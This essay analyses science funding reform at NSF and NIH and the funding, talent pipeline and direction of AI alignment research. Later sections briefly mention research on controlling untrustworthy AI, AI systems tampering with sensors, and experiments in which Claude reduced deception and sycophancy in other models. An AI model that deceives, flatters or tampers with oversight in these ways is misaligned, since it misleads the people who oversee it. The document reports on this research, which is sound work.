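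That evidence will be scarce because there will be few laboratories. The original proposal, rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, suggested 20 of them at $10–50 million a year each. At those prices, $1.5 billion would pay for 6 to 30 laboratories for five years, so a single great success could determine their average result.

Citation counts may also miss the value of a new instrument or public dataset, so NSF could ask independent experts to judge whether each laboratory had removed its bottleneck, using criteria written before the work began. It could also track the teams it turns down after phase zero. If some of them reach the same goal with other money, the full award may have mattered less than choosing a good team.

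Supporters think the gap in current funding is large enough to justify the attempt. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) argues that focused research organisations have already shown that such teams can build the foundations of new research fields. These successes are good evidence that the model can work, but weaker evidence of how often it would work if NSF expanded it.

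Kratsios's report recommends giving each federal science agency a metascience unit, a team that studies how the agency funds research, with the authority to make other offices join trials. An NIH unit, for example, could randomly choose which review panels use golden tickets, then compare the novelty and citations of projects funded by panels with and without them. IFP, a think tank, also argues that agencies need such units to run experiments and analyse their own data.

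This would be better evidence than some of what the report uses. Kratsios writes that HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at "nearly double the rate" of their peers, which reflects the 96% estimate rather than the more conventional 43%. The report also says outsiders' contributions surged after a star's death, although their papers rose by only 8.6%. Kratsios accepts that slower progress may be natural in a mature field, but answers that people have often thought a field was nearly finished shortly before it was transformed. Those cases are a good reason to keep exploring, but they aren't evidence that different grant rules would bring the next transformation sooner.

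### Other changes at the same time

NSF started X-Labs while cutting funding for many university scientists. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, found that NSF's research account was about $7.2 billion in both 2024 and 2026, but the directorate that runs X-Labs grew by 46%, to $901 million, while the six older research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%. Funding for biology fell by 27% and for the social sciences by 40%. The newer directorate gained only about a third of what the others lost, so X-Labs cannot account for all of the cuts.

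If X-Labs do better than university groups in 2031, the cause could be their organisation, their larger budgets or the cuts to the groups used for comparison. The original X-Labs proposal would have funded them by reallocating agencies' existing budgets, so this problem was foreseeable. A fairer test would give university groups similar sums for comparable work.

R&D World reported that NSF had cancelled or suspended roughly 1,400 grants since early 2025 and that its new research grants fell from 11,000 to about 8,800 in a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Algae as Analogy in an Age of Disruption and Transition Complexity* reported that by April 2026, NSF's awards for the fiscal year had reached only about 20% of their usual volume, and NIH's about 50%. AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026) reported that NSF had left $1 billion unspent.

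Total spending does not show these changes. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Is Dismantling the U.S. Scientific Research Machine* (2026), put federal research spending at about $200 billion in 2026, roughly the same as under earlier administrations. But scientists respond to their own chances of winning and keeping a grant. If those chances fall while an agency is encouraging risk, applicants may become more cautious, even though the new rules alone would have made them bolder.

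According to *White House Calls for Science Funding Shake-Up* (McKenzie, 2026), a White House budget memorandum issued with Kratsios's report directs agencies to favour the physical sciences over the life sciences. Because of this shift, comparing an agency's grants before and after a reform would partly compare physics with biology, where citation habits differ.

Even the number of papers could become a misleading measure of how much research scientists do. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?* warns that proposed rules from the White House budget office would require scientists to get approval before using grants to pay publication costs. Scientists might then publish fewer papers, or publish in different journals, without doing any less research.

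Grant terminations matter most for tests of longer funding, because longer funding encourages scientists to take risks only if they expect to keep it. If officials have a 10% chance of cancelling a grant each year, a seven-year grant has a 48% chance of lasting its full term (0.9⁷). At 2% a year, the chance is 87%. If an agency offers longer grants while cancelling existing ones, scientists may behave as if the new grants were short, and the agency may wrongly conclude that length does not matter.

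### The dispute over who should choose

People who disagree about the Trump administration often agree that the old system needed reform. Michael Lauer told Statecraft that some of his senior NIH colleagues had also recognised that it was fundamentally broken. Francis Collins, a former NIH director, told Scientific American that rebuilding after the recent upheaval "can't just be a return to the exact same framework." City Journal praised Kratsios's report for encouraging agencies to experiment with lotteries, golden tickets and funding people instead of projects.

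Much of the disagreement is about the administration that would carry out these ideas. Ars Technica's *White House report says Trump can usher in a "new golden age" of science* (2026) described the report as surprising from an administration that had proposed deep research cuts and tried to let political appointees terminate grants awarded on scientific merit. *Tentative agreement on how science should be supported?* (Clancy, October 2026) quoted Ari Schulman of The New Atlantis, who sees two stories in the administration's policy, one about better science and more freedom for researchers and the other about a crackdown on elite universities and diversity programmes.

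Kratsios argues that elected governments should decide which national goals public money serves, while scientists remain free to design and carry out the research. Review panels let officials blame the scientific community for poor decisions. An official named as responsible for a portfolio might have more reason to back a promising but unpopular idea.

The same official could also have more reason to be cautious. Failed experiments attract scrutiny from Congress, as Kratsios points out, and political appointees are exposed to that pressure too. They may also leave office before a long project produces anything. Giving them more power would then replace a panel's preference for consensus with a preference for quick or politically useful results.

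Whether appointees already influence individual NSF awards is in dispute. McKenzie reported that Democrats on the House Science Committee asked whether Kratsios's office was overriding NSF's decisions. Kratsios denied any involvement in reviewing individual grants, but Representative George Whitesides said his office had received information to the contrary. NSF did not answer when McKenzie asked whether political appointees were involved.

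NSF could make such influence easier to detect by recording the reviewers' recommendation, the programme officer's choice, and any later change and who made it. These records would also help researchers judge the reforms, because without them the data would not distinguish a programme officer who rescues a bold proposal from an appointee who blocks an unwelcome one. Both would appear only as departures from the panel's ranking.

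## Who funds alignment research and who sets its direction

NIH's directors still see a panel's scores before they decide which grants to award. In alignment research, much of the funding that doesn't come from AI companies comes from private foundations, whose own staff find, assess and approve the grants. By one estimate from late 2025, only 30 to 60 people worldwide work seriously on AI safety grantmaking. They have far more influence over what gets tried than any member of an NIH panel.

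### Companies, philanthropies and governments

AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ alignment researchers but do not publish comparable budgets for the work. A company job resembles investigator funding in that a researcher's pay does not depend on a plan set out years in advance, but it is not necessarily more secure. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of its computing power over four years, but disbanded the team ten months later, after the team's leaders left.

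The largest outside funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and building the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026.

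Only part of this funding goes to alignment research. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, which would be 7% of that year's total. Transformer gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

Governments also fund some alignment research. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications in the first round. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%, compared with 13.0% for NIH's standard grants in 2025.

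Part of the project's £27 million comes from other governments, charities and AI companies. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the money supports ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading companies. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, which made the companies' influence on the choice of projects less direct.

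Announced AI safety programmes in the UK, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union total roughly $340 million. Much of that is spread over several years, and some pays for testing AI models rather than aligning them. Coefficient Giving committed slightly more in 2025 alone.

### Concentration among outside funders

The table shows approximate philanthropic funding for AI safety. Many of the figures are best guesses based on public announcements, and those for 2026 are forecasts made in the middle of the year.

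| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | 2026, expected ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 30 |
| Smaller funds | 16 | 63 |
| Total | 541 | 1,793 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 74% | 56% |

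Coefficient Giving's share for 2025 is 71% based on its own total of $351 million, which seems to cover fewer kinds of grant. Reasonable round figures are 70% for 2025 and 55% for 2026.

Another way to express concentration is to ask how many funders of equal size would be equally concentrated. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the funders' shares of the total, the number is

1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

which rises from 1.8 in 2025 to 2.7 in 2026. Much of that increase depends on the OpenAI Foundation, whose expected $250 million is an estimate. Without it, Coefficient Giving's share in 2026 would be 65%.

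The table may count some money twice, because Coefficient Giving supports some smaller grantmakers, and funders sometimes make grants through one another. If $20 million of the other funders' 2025 total came from Coefficient Giving, then Coefficient Giving's true share was 77%. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says that the organization also directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all causes. A researcher who wants that money still has to convince the same staff.

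The table also leaves out government programmes and company budgets. If AI companies had spent a hypothetical $500 million on their own alignment research in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share would have been 38% instead of 70%. The 70% therefore describes the options for someone seeking a philanthropic grant, not the whole field.

### How long the grants last

Open calls for proposals mostly offer short project grants. The table gives the terms from Open Philanthropy's draft call for proposals (2021) and *Request for Proposals* (2025), UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), and Schmidt Sciences (2026), a foundation that funds academic research.

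| Call | Size of grant | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Up to $750,000 | Up to 2 years, without renewal |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | $50,000 to $5 million | 6 months to 2 years for a single project |
| Alignment Project, 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | 6 to 24 months |
| Schmidt Sciences, 2026 | Up to $5 million | 1 to 3 years |

These grants are shorter than most NIH project grants, but in Manso's model what counts is how many attempts fit into a grant, not how many years it lasts. Someone experimenting on a language model may learn within three months whether a method works, so a two-year grant allows eight attempts. With the same chances as in the earlier worked example, the new method is worth trying first if its initial chance of success is at least

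0.5 / (1 + 7 × 0.235) = 0.19

A theorist who needs a year for each attempt gets only two attempts in a two-year grant, which raises the threshold to 40%. If one attempt takes the full two years, the threshold is 50%, so the new idea has to look as good as the familiar one from the start. Two-year grants could therefore discourage slow theoretical work but not quick experiments, even if funders valued both equally.

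Unlike medical funders, some alignment funders have a reason to favor short grants, because they expect AI to transform society within a few years and a seven-year project might then finish too late to help. If they are wrong about the timing, they will have passed over slow research that could have been useful.

The Alignment Project's terms are also stricter about failure than those in Manso's model. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after recipients report on milestones. If recipients cannot complete a project and have no valid reason, funders may stop paying or ask for part of the money back. Researchers who complete an experiment with a disappointing result should keep their funding, but those who want to abandon the plan halfway have less protection. The agreement also ends if the researcher moves to another university.

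Coefficient Giving's largest grants are closer to investigator funding, because they support organisations rather than single projects. In 2026 its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. But the organisations' leaders get most of the freedom to choose what to study, and a junior researcher may have no more choice of topic than under a project grant.

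### Finding a second funder

A rejection matters less if another funder can judge the idea independently, which is realistic for small projects. In 2025, Manifund, an online platform where individual grantmakers each decide what to fund, made 234 grants averaging about $26,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made 89 grants averaging about $390,000, and Coefficient Giving made 226 averaging about $1.8 million.

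Someone who needs $20 million has far fewer options, since that is two thirds of what SFF expects to give in 2026. The grant to Resolution was larger than the $141 million that all the other funders in the table together gave in 2025.

Some apparent alternatives also depend on the main funder. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, runs a grant programme with $12 million from Open Philanthropy. Its *Grantmaking* page says the programme can consider only researchers nominated by experts with strong track records, because it lacks the staff to assess more. This excludes outsiders whom no such expert knows. Established groups have a wider choice of funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF among FAR.AI's backers.

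The Alignment Project seemed to offer another independent route to funding. UK AISI told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for future rounds, the next of which would open in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said a similar programme was unlikely that year. Several members of the team that ran the project left to help found Resolution, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. Resolution then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). It is not clear whether the departures and the change of plan are connected, but some of the people who ran a major alternative to Coefficient Giving now depend on it for money.

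Funders can also help a rejected applicant by passing the proposal on. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* said the funder might share promising proposals with others. But nobody seems to have published what happens to ideas that alignment funders reject. Funders could find out by surveying unsuccessful applicants, as NIH's evaluators did for the Pioneer Award.

### Whether dominant agendas deter outsiders

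Funders can discourage an idea before anyone proposes it. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three others, which it advised applicants to avoid if they had a choice. One of the three was "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", meaning entirely new approaches to aligning AI far more capable than people. Another was conceptual work on the risks from AI. Open Philanthropy said that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew and did not rank areas by importance.

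The high bar may have been sensible, since most moonshots fail and conceptual work is hard to judge, but it may also have kept some people from applying.

Coefficient Giving now often chooses a project first and then looks for someone to run it. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 post recruiting staff for Coefficient Giving, says the organisation closed one call for proposals to free staff for this work. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they want to support. Like DARPA's use of programme managers, this approach can fill gaps that applicants overlook, but it also gives a few people more control over the field's direction.

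Alignment funders seem to welcome eminent researchers from other fields. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help the Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, and it did so 12 days after their first conversation. The Alignment Project funded the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. Researchers from cryptography and other fields founded RESI, an institute that aims to make superintelligence safe by design. Like most of the scientists who entered a life-science subfield after its star scientist died, these people had already succeeded elsewhere, so their arrival is little evidence of how an unknown researcher with an unusual idea would fare.

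The mix of research has also changed. One history of AI safety, compiled in 2026, lists 323 events since 2005, such as new organisations, major publications and grants. Foundational and strategic work, including philosophy and mathematical theories of ideal agents, made up 67% of the events from 2005 to 2013 but only 6% from 2024 to mid-2026. Technical work, much of it experiments on existing AI models, rose to about 60%.

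The drop is smaller in absolute terms. The early period has only nine events, so 67% is six. The later period has 82 events other than grants, and 6% of those is about five, in less than a third of the time. Foundational work may therefore have continued at a similar or faster pace while everything else grew. Even that comparison is uncertain, because the records for recent years are more complete.

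Better methods plausibly explain the shift. Before large language models, researchers had few capable systems to test, so they reasoned about hypothetical ones. Experiments on these models then produced techniques that companies wanted. The number of papers on training AI with human feedback and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Commercial success shows that these techniques make better products, but not that they will keep much more capable systems under control.

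There is also some evidence of incumbents' influence. By early 2025, Good Ventures had stopped funding several categories of work, including organisations linked to the rationalist community, an online movement concerned with reasoning and AI risk. One such organisation was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had led the mathematical work on ideal agents and moved from technical research to policy and communications in 2024. Across all funders, however, research on ideal agents received more grant money per paper than the average for the field, according to the same history, while interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received about 37 times less than its number of papers would predict.

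Outside grants therefore do not explain the growth of interpretability research well. Company money may explain it better, because researchers on a company's payroll do not need grants. Companies may favour experiments because they work, because they suit existing products, or both. We cannot tell which from the available figures.

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable arm stopped funding AI safety for reasons unrelated to the recipients' research. It had given at least $18.7 million to the field that year. Economists could study the effect by comparing what the recipients did next with the work of similar researchers who had other funders, much as Azoulay and colleagues compared subfields after a star scientist's death. No study appears to have made this comparison or measured how concentrated funding, short grants or dominant laboratories affect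 the results of alignment research.

### One dominant funder or several

The main argument for more large funders is that many organisations could not survive losing their one large funder. By one estimate in early 2025, many AI safety groups received about 80% of their budget from Good Ventures. A single programme officer's doubts can threaten an organisation that depends so heavily on one funder. Groups may also drop ideas that they expect the funder to dislike. One donor adviser recalled strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan.

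A single funder's staff may also share blind spots, particularly if they agree about which risks matter most. Good Ventures legally cannot pay for political campaigns because it is a private foundation. Coefficient Giving has called for more independent funders, and estimates that the opportunities it recommends to other donors are typically 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants.

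Sceptics reply that new foundations would compete for the same few grantmakers. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and made more than $140 million in grants that year. According to the May 2026 post, each new recruit was expected to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and Coefficient Giving had extended its deadline because too few people had applied.

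A commenter on the post, who had assessed grants for SFF, doubted that a shortage of skilled grantmakers was the constraint. The commenter argued that good grants should not be hard to find, because several well-known organisations could each use another $10 million. The post's author said such gaps exist because some organisations want to rely less on Coefficient Giving, some could spend more but not well enough to meet its standard, and some are waiting for its staff to assess them. More staff at Coefficient Giving would fix the delays but would not make organisations less dependent on it. Another funder could help with both, and might also judge some of the rejected requests more favourably.

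Several funders would pay for some of the same work, perhaps unknowingly. A harmful project, such as a supposed safety project that speeds up the development of dangerous AI, would also be more likely to find a backer. If any one funder can act alone, the one most optimistic about a project decides whether it goes ahead, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose funders judge independently, and each has a 20% chance of approving a good but unusual idea and a 5% chance of approving a harmful one.

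| Arrangement | Chance that the good idea gets money | Chance that the harmful one does |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 20% | 5% |
| Five funders, any of which can approve alone | 67% | 23% |
| Five funders, two of which must approve | 26% | 2% |

When any one of five funders can approve a project alone, unusual but harmless projects and potentially harmful ones are both much more likely to be funded than with a single funder. Requiring two of the five to approve funds more of the harmless projects than a single funder would, and fewer of the harmful ones. Funders could require two approvals only for projects that might do serious harm, and let any one of them fund unusual but harmless projects alone.

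These gains disappear if the funders all think alike. Five foundations that hire from the same circle and exchange opinions before deciding may behave much like one. They could reduce this problem by sharing facts about possible dangers early but withholding their opinions of a proposal's promise until each has decided. A field with a single funder also has no protection from that funder's mistakes. Another commenter on the May 2026 post cited Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 as one that looks bad in hindsight.

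### New wealth from AI companies

Much more money may soon be available. Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which came to about $37.8 billion in total at the company's February 2026 valuation. The pledges are not legally binding, and the money can go to any cause. The shares will be easier to sell once the company is publicly traded. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimates that $40 billion a year in giving depends on two stock-market listings.

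If the co-founders gave a tenth of the $37.8 billion to AI safety each year, they would triple the total funding expected for 2026. Their donations could make funding either much more or much less concentrated. If they gave it all through Coefficient Giving, its share would rise to 86%, but if they used independent funders, its share would fall to 18%.

Independent foundations would still share some risks if their money came from the same companies. A fall in AI share prices could force all of them to cut grants at once. FTX's charitable arm announced about $160 million at its launch, far more than the AI safety grants it is known to have made before FTX collapsed. Organisations therefore have reason not to hire on the basis of pledges.

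Donors who became rich from AI companies may share those companies' views. Some critics expect them to favour technical research that companies can use over campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence. Separate offices would not correct that bias. Donors could reduce it by giving some money to funders who disagree with them and letting those funders choose grants without asking for approval.

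Coefficient Giving is already making larger grants, partly to give organisations time to expand before any new money arrives. It says that staff time is the main limit on its growth and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them.

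## Whether alignment research is short of able people

Training programmes in alignment research turn many people away, which is odd if the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. Most newcomers seem to enter through a fellowship, which usually lasts a few months and pairs them with an experienced researcher. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, 2,000 to 2,500 people are likely to finish one in 2026.

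The 3% acceptance rate probably understates a person's chance of getting a place, because one person can apply to several programmes. If every programme accepted 3% of applications, 2,250 fellows would imply 75,000 applications. If each person applied to ten programmes, those applications would come from 7,500 people, and 30% of them would get a place. Ten is a hypothetical number, and nobody seems to have published the real one.

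Many fellowships also admit fewer people than they have room for, so a surplus of talent cannot be the whole explanation. Either few applicants are good enough, or the programmes fail to recognise those who are. Some receive thousands of applications in a single round, which leaves staff little time for each, and even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well. If assessment scores and later performance both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.5, a programme that admits its top-scoring 3% will take only about a fifth of the applicants who would have performed in the top 3%. The others can apply elsewhere, but they may be rejected again if every programme looks for the same things.

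### Too few people to supervise newcomers

Fellows then have to find jobs. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs one of the most prestigious fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that organisations have too few senior researchers to supervise junior ones, even when they have the money to hire. They therefore look for people who need little supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from researchers they already trust. The skill they find hardest to teach is research taste, the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones without constant guidance. MATS chose which organisations to include and reported impressions rather than counts, so the interviews are better evidence that the problem exists than of its size.

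METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes a similar shortage. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR could raise the money to grow many times larger but could not find the people, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026). METR had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year. Vacancies at that salary suggest that the people it wants are rare, though part of the shortage may come from competition with AI companies for the same people.

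A field may be short of supervisors because it lacks able people or because it organises them badly. Suppose a field has 400 senior researchers, each supervising three juniors for three years, and a quarter of those juniors become able to supervise others. The table shows what happens if the juniors are more able, or if senior researchers get enough help to take on a fourth junior.

| Situation | Openings for juniors each year | New supervisors each year | Yearly growth in supervisors |
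|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 100 | 25% |
| Half of juniors become supervisors | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| Each senior researcher supervises four juniors | 533 | 133 | 33% |
| Both changes | 533 | 267 | 67% |

These numbers are invented and don't account for supervisors leaving. They show that a field that has grown quickly can be short of senior people for years even if nothing is wrong with its recruits or organisations.

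Some of the evidence does point to organisations as the constraint. MATS found that a few larger ones had the capacity for more people but were held back by internal limits on headcount. Research managers, who support other people's research, are particularly hard to find, although a good one need not be an outstanding researcher. Other sciences and industries presumably employ many people with that skill. But a hiring manager who has met hundreds of applicants and wanted none of them may be right that they were not able enough.

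Training programmes and employers could collect the data to separate the two explanations.

| Test | If able people are scarce | If organisations are wasting them |
|---|---|---|
| Fill empty fellowship places by lottery among applicants just below the bar | The extra fellows do much worse than those just above it | They do about as well |
| Give research managers to some senior researchers, chosen at random | They supervise no more juniors, or the juniors' work gets worse | They supervise more juniors equally well |
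| Follow applicants whom every programme rejected | Few do notable research elsewhere | Many do |
| Pay established scientists from other fields to retrain | Few learn to lead alignment projects | Many do within a year or two |

Current figures cannot replace these tests. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded an organisation. This is good evidence that its fellows find work, but not that the applicants it rejected would have done badly.

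New programmes could provide a version of the last test. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists an Anthropic Residency that pays established technical leaders to do research for six weeks to six months. If its residents can soon supervise others, the field may have been looking for senior people in the wrong places. But they will add little if nobody creates posts for them, like the émigré mathematicians who reached American departments with few vacancies.

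### The argument from rare ability

Some alignment researchers think that better training and management would not help much, because the hardest conceptual problems need insight that few people have. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) argues that most of the field works on easy problems rather than the ones that matter for human survival, and that most of the new people and money have gone to the easy problems too.

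Wentworth imagines two new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the sensors people rely on have been tampered with. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, realises she has made no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a judge. He soon has small but tangible results, so funders keep supporting him. If this happens often enough, most of the field will be working on problems like Bob's, whether or not they are the important ones.

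In Wentworth's account, selection is only part of the explanation. Many newcomers glimpse the hard part of a problem, can't see how to start, and switch to something easier without quite noticing. Physicists often see how to start right away. Wentworth thinks the work requires roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, and blames the shortage mainly on recruiting through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. These clubs attract fairly typical science students.

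The essay's evidence for this is mostly personal experience, and Wentworth assumes that most current work misses the important problems. A later reviewer on the forum LessWrong said the essay misdescribed the technical background of MATS fellows, and argued that much of what it calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for solvable problems. Another reviewer found the essay insightful about newcomers turning away from hard problems and about the recruiting clubs, but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity, without attacking the whole problem directly.

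Even if Wentworth is right about the level required, many people have reached it. The world trains many physicists, and alignment organisations could try to hire them, so the shortage Wentworth describes is largely a recruitment problem.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a much stronger claim in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. They think alignment is solvable but that nobody alive is close to solving it, and they doubt that today's researchers could tell a real solution from one that only seems to work. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to make gold. In most sciences, failed experiments eventually correct such mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the first serious mistake with a superintelligent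 AI to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose using biotechnology to raise human intelligence one or two steps above that of Albert Einstein or John von Neumann. Researchers that able might notice when they were rationalising, and stop expecting clever ideas to work when those ideas would fail. They would also have ordinary human emotions and motives, which Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect of an AI system.

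Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) gives a reason why extra intelligence might help safety more than it helps the development of dangerous AI. People trying to make powerful AI safe may get only one attempt at the decisive step, so they depend more on working things out in advance than the people building it, who can fail many times and learn from each attempt. In an earlier essay, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen set a goal of creating many people seven standard deviations above average in cognitive ability. If a bell curve holds that far from the average, about one person in a trillion would be that able by chance. A team of them could not be recruited, because there is only a roughly 1% chance that even one exists among the eight billion people alive.

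If solving a problem requires ability above some threshold, making researchers more able can achieve far more than recruiting more of them. Suppose that only people at least four standard deviations above average in ability can make progress, and that a field recruits at random from everyone more than two standard deviations above. Of 1,000 recruits, about one or two could make progress. If every recruit gained one standard deviation, about 59 could. Without a threshold, moderately able researchers would still contribute something, so recruiting more of them would look much more useful.

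The much greater success of mathematical Olympiad gold medallists is evidence that exceptional ability matters. But the problems they solved were within human reach, so their records cannot show that alignment is beyond it. There is also no good evidence that raising intelligence would make researchers better at recognising their own mistakes, and Benson-Tilsen accepts that very clever people can still deceive themselves.

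The argument depends heavily on whether researchers have only one attempt. If failures in today's AI systems resemble those of much more capable ones, researchers can find and correct many mistakes safely. But if superintelligence fails in new ways, experience with today's systems may give them false confidence.

Enhancement would also take a long time, because methods that select or edit an embryo's genes help only after the child has grown up. Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhancement cannot work as a plan alongside a race to build superintelligence, and that governments must stop the race first. Benson-Tilsen also gives priority to a pause, but his 2026 essay *New cause area* argues that having a way out in 40 years instead of 50 would still reduce the risk of extinction, perhaps by about a percentage point. Even if these writers are right that today's researchers are not able enough,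 their remedy might not arrive in time without a pause.

### How institutions could produce the same pattern

Alice's story could end differently with another funder. She learned something useful in her first few months but had no result to show. Manso's model supports tolerating that kind of early failure. However, most open calls for alignment research offered short grants, and Open Philanthropy discouraged entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

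Publication and hiring create similar pressure. A junior researcher who needs a paper before the next job application has reason to choose an experiment that is sure to produce one. Fellows mostly choose from projects that mentors have already defined. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) treats these projects as the field's bets on its next researchers. The organisations that MATS interviewed strongly preferred people who could quickly run experiments within an existing research programme. MATS thinks training people who can start a new programme might be more valuable to the field, but fewer employers would currently hire such people.

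Wentworth also describes institutional causes. He says that funders reward visible progress, and that the head of an AI company has reason to adopt whichever theory of safety lets the company keep racing. Even very able researchers might turn to easier problems under those conditions.

Foundational work shrank as a share of the field, and rare ability and poor incentives could each explain why. Most newcomers may have been unable to contribute to it and gone elsewhere, or some may have been able to contribute but found money and jobs in other areas.

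MIRI's history gives somewhat more support to the view that the problems are exceptionally hard. It paid people for years to work directly on foundational questions, with little need to publish in academic journals, before moving away from technical research. Conventional incentives therefore cannot explain why it did not succeed. But MIRI was one small organisation with a shared outlook, so it may have missed approaches that other able people would have tried.

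The physicists and mathematicians whom Wentworth met at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, are evidence for both views. He says many of them saw ways to approach the hard problems, which suggests that ability matters. But they were already trained and interested, so the field can try to recruit more people like them without waiting for enhanced humans.

A funder could test these explanations by randomly assigning researchers who meet a high technical standard to two kinds of funding. Half would receive ordinary two-year grants, and the others would receive five years of salary at the same annual amount, with no duty to publish. If the researchers with more freedom move to harder problems and make progress, incentives were an important limit. If they move but get stuck, they may lack the ability, or the problems may need more time. If they stay with easier work, they may prefer it, or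 they may still expect later employers to want papers.

The results would be hard to judge because researchers disagree about what counts as progress. Wentworth would probably give little credit for a better score on a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions), while another judge might see no use in a new mathematical definition. Critics and supporters of current research could agree on some criteria before the trial, then score the work without knowing which kind of grant paid for it.

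### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems can now do some of this research themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment with nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6. Their task was to find better ways for a weak AI model to train a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic scored each method by

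(performance after training − weak model's performance) / (strong model's best possible performance − weak model's performance)

so a score of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means that it reached its full potential.

Two human researchers spent seven days improving four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding when Anthropic tested it, but their second-best made coding performance worse. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system.

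In August 2026 Anthropic reported a broader experiment, in which Claude tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each kind, Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, averaged over several benchmarks. The best methods also worked on tests Claude had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

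For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods proposed by six experienced researchers closed 20%. This comparison favours Claude, which made more than 150 attempts in one run, whereas the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing the results. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one, so the best researcher did much better than the human average.

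Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its usual alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result is better evidence of practical value than the April trial, but Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

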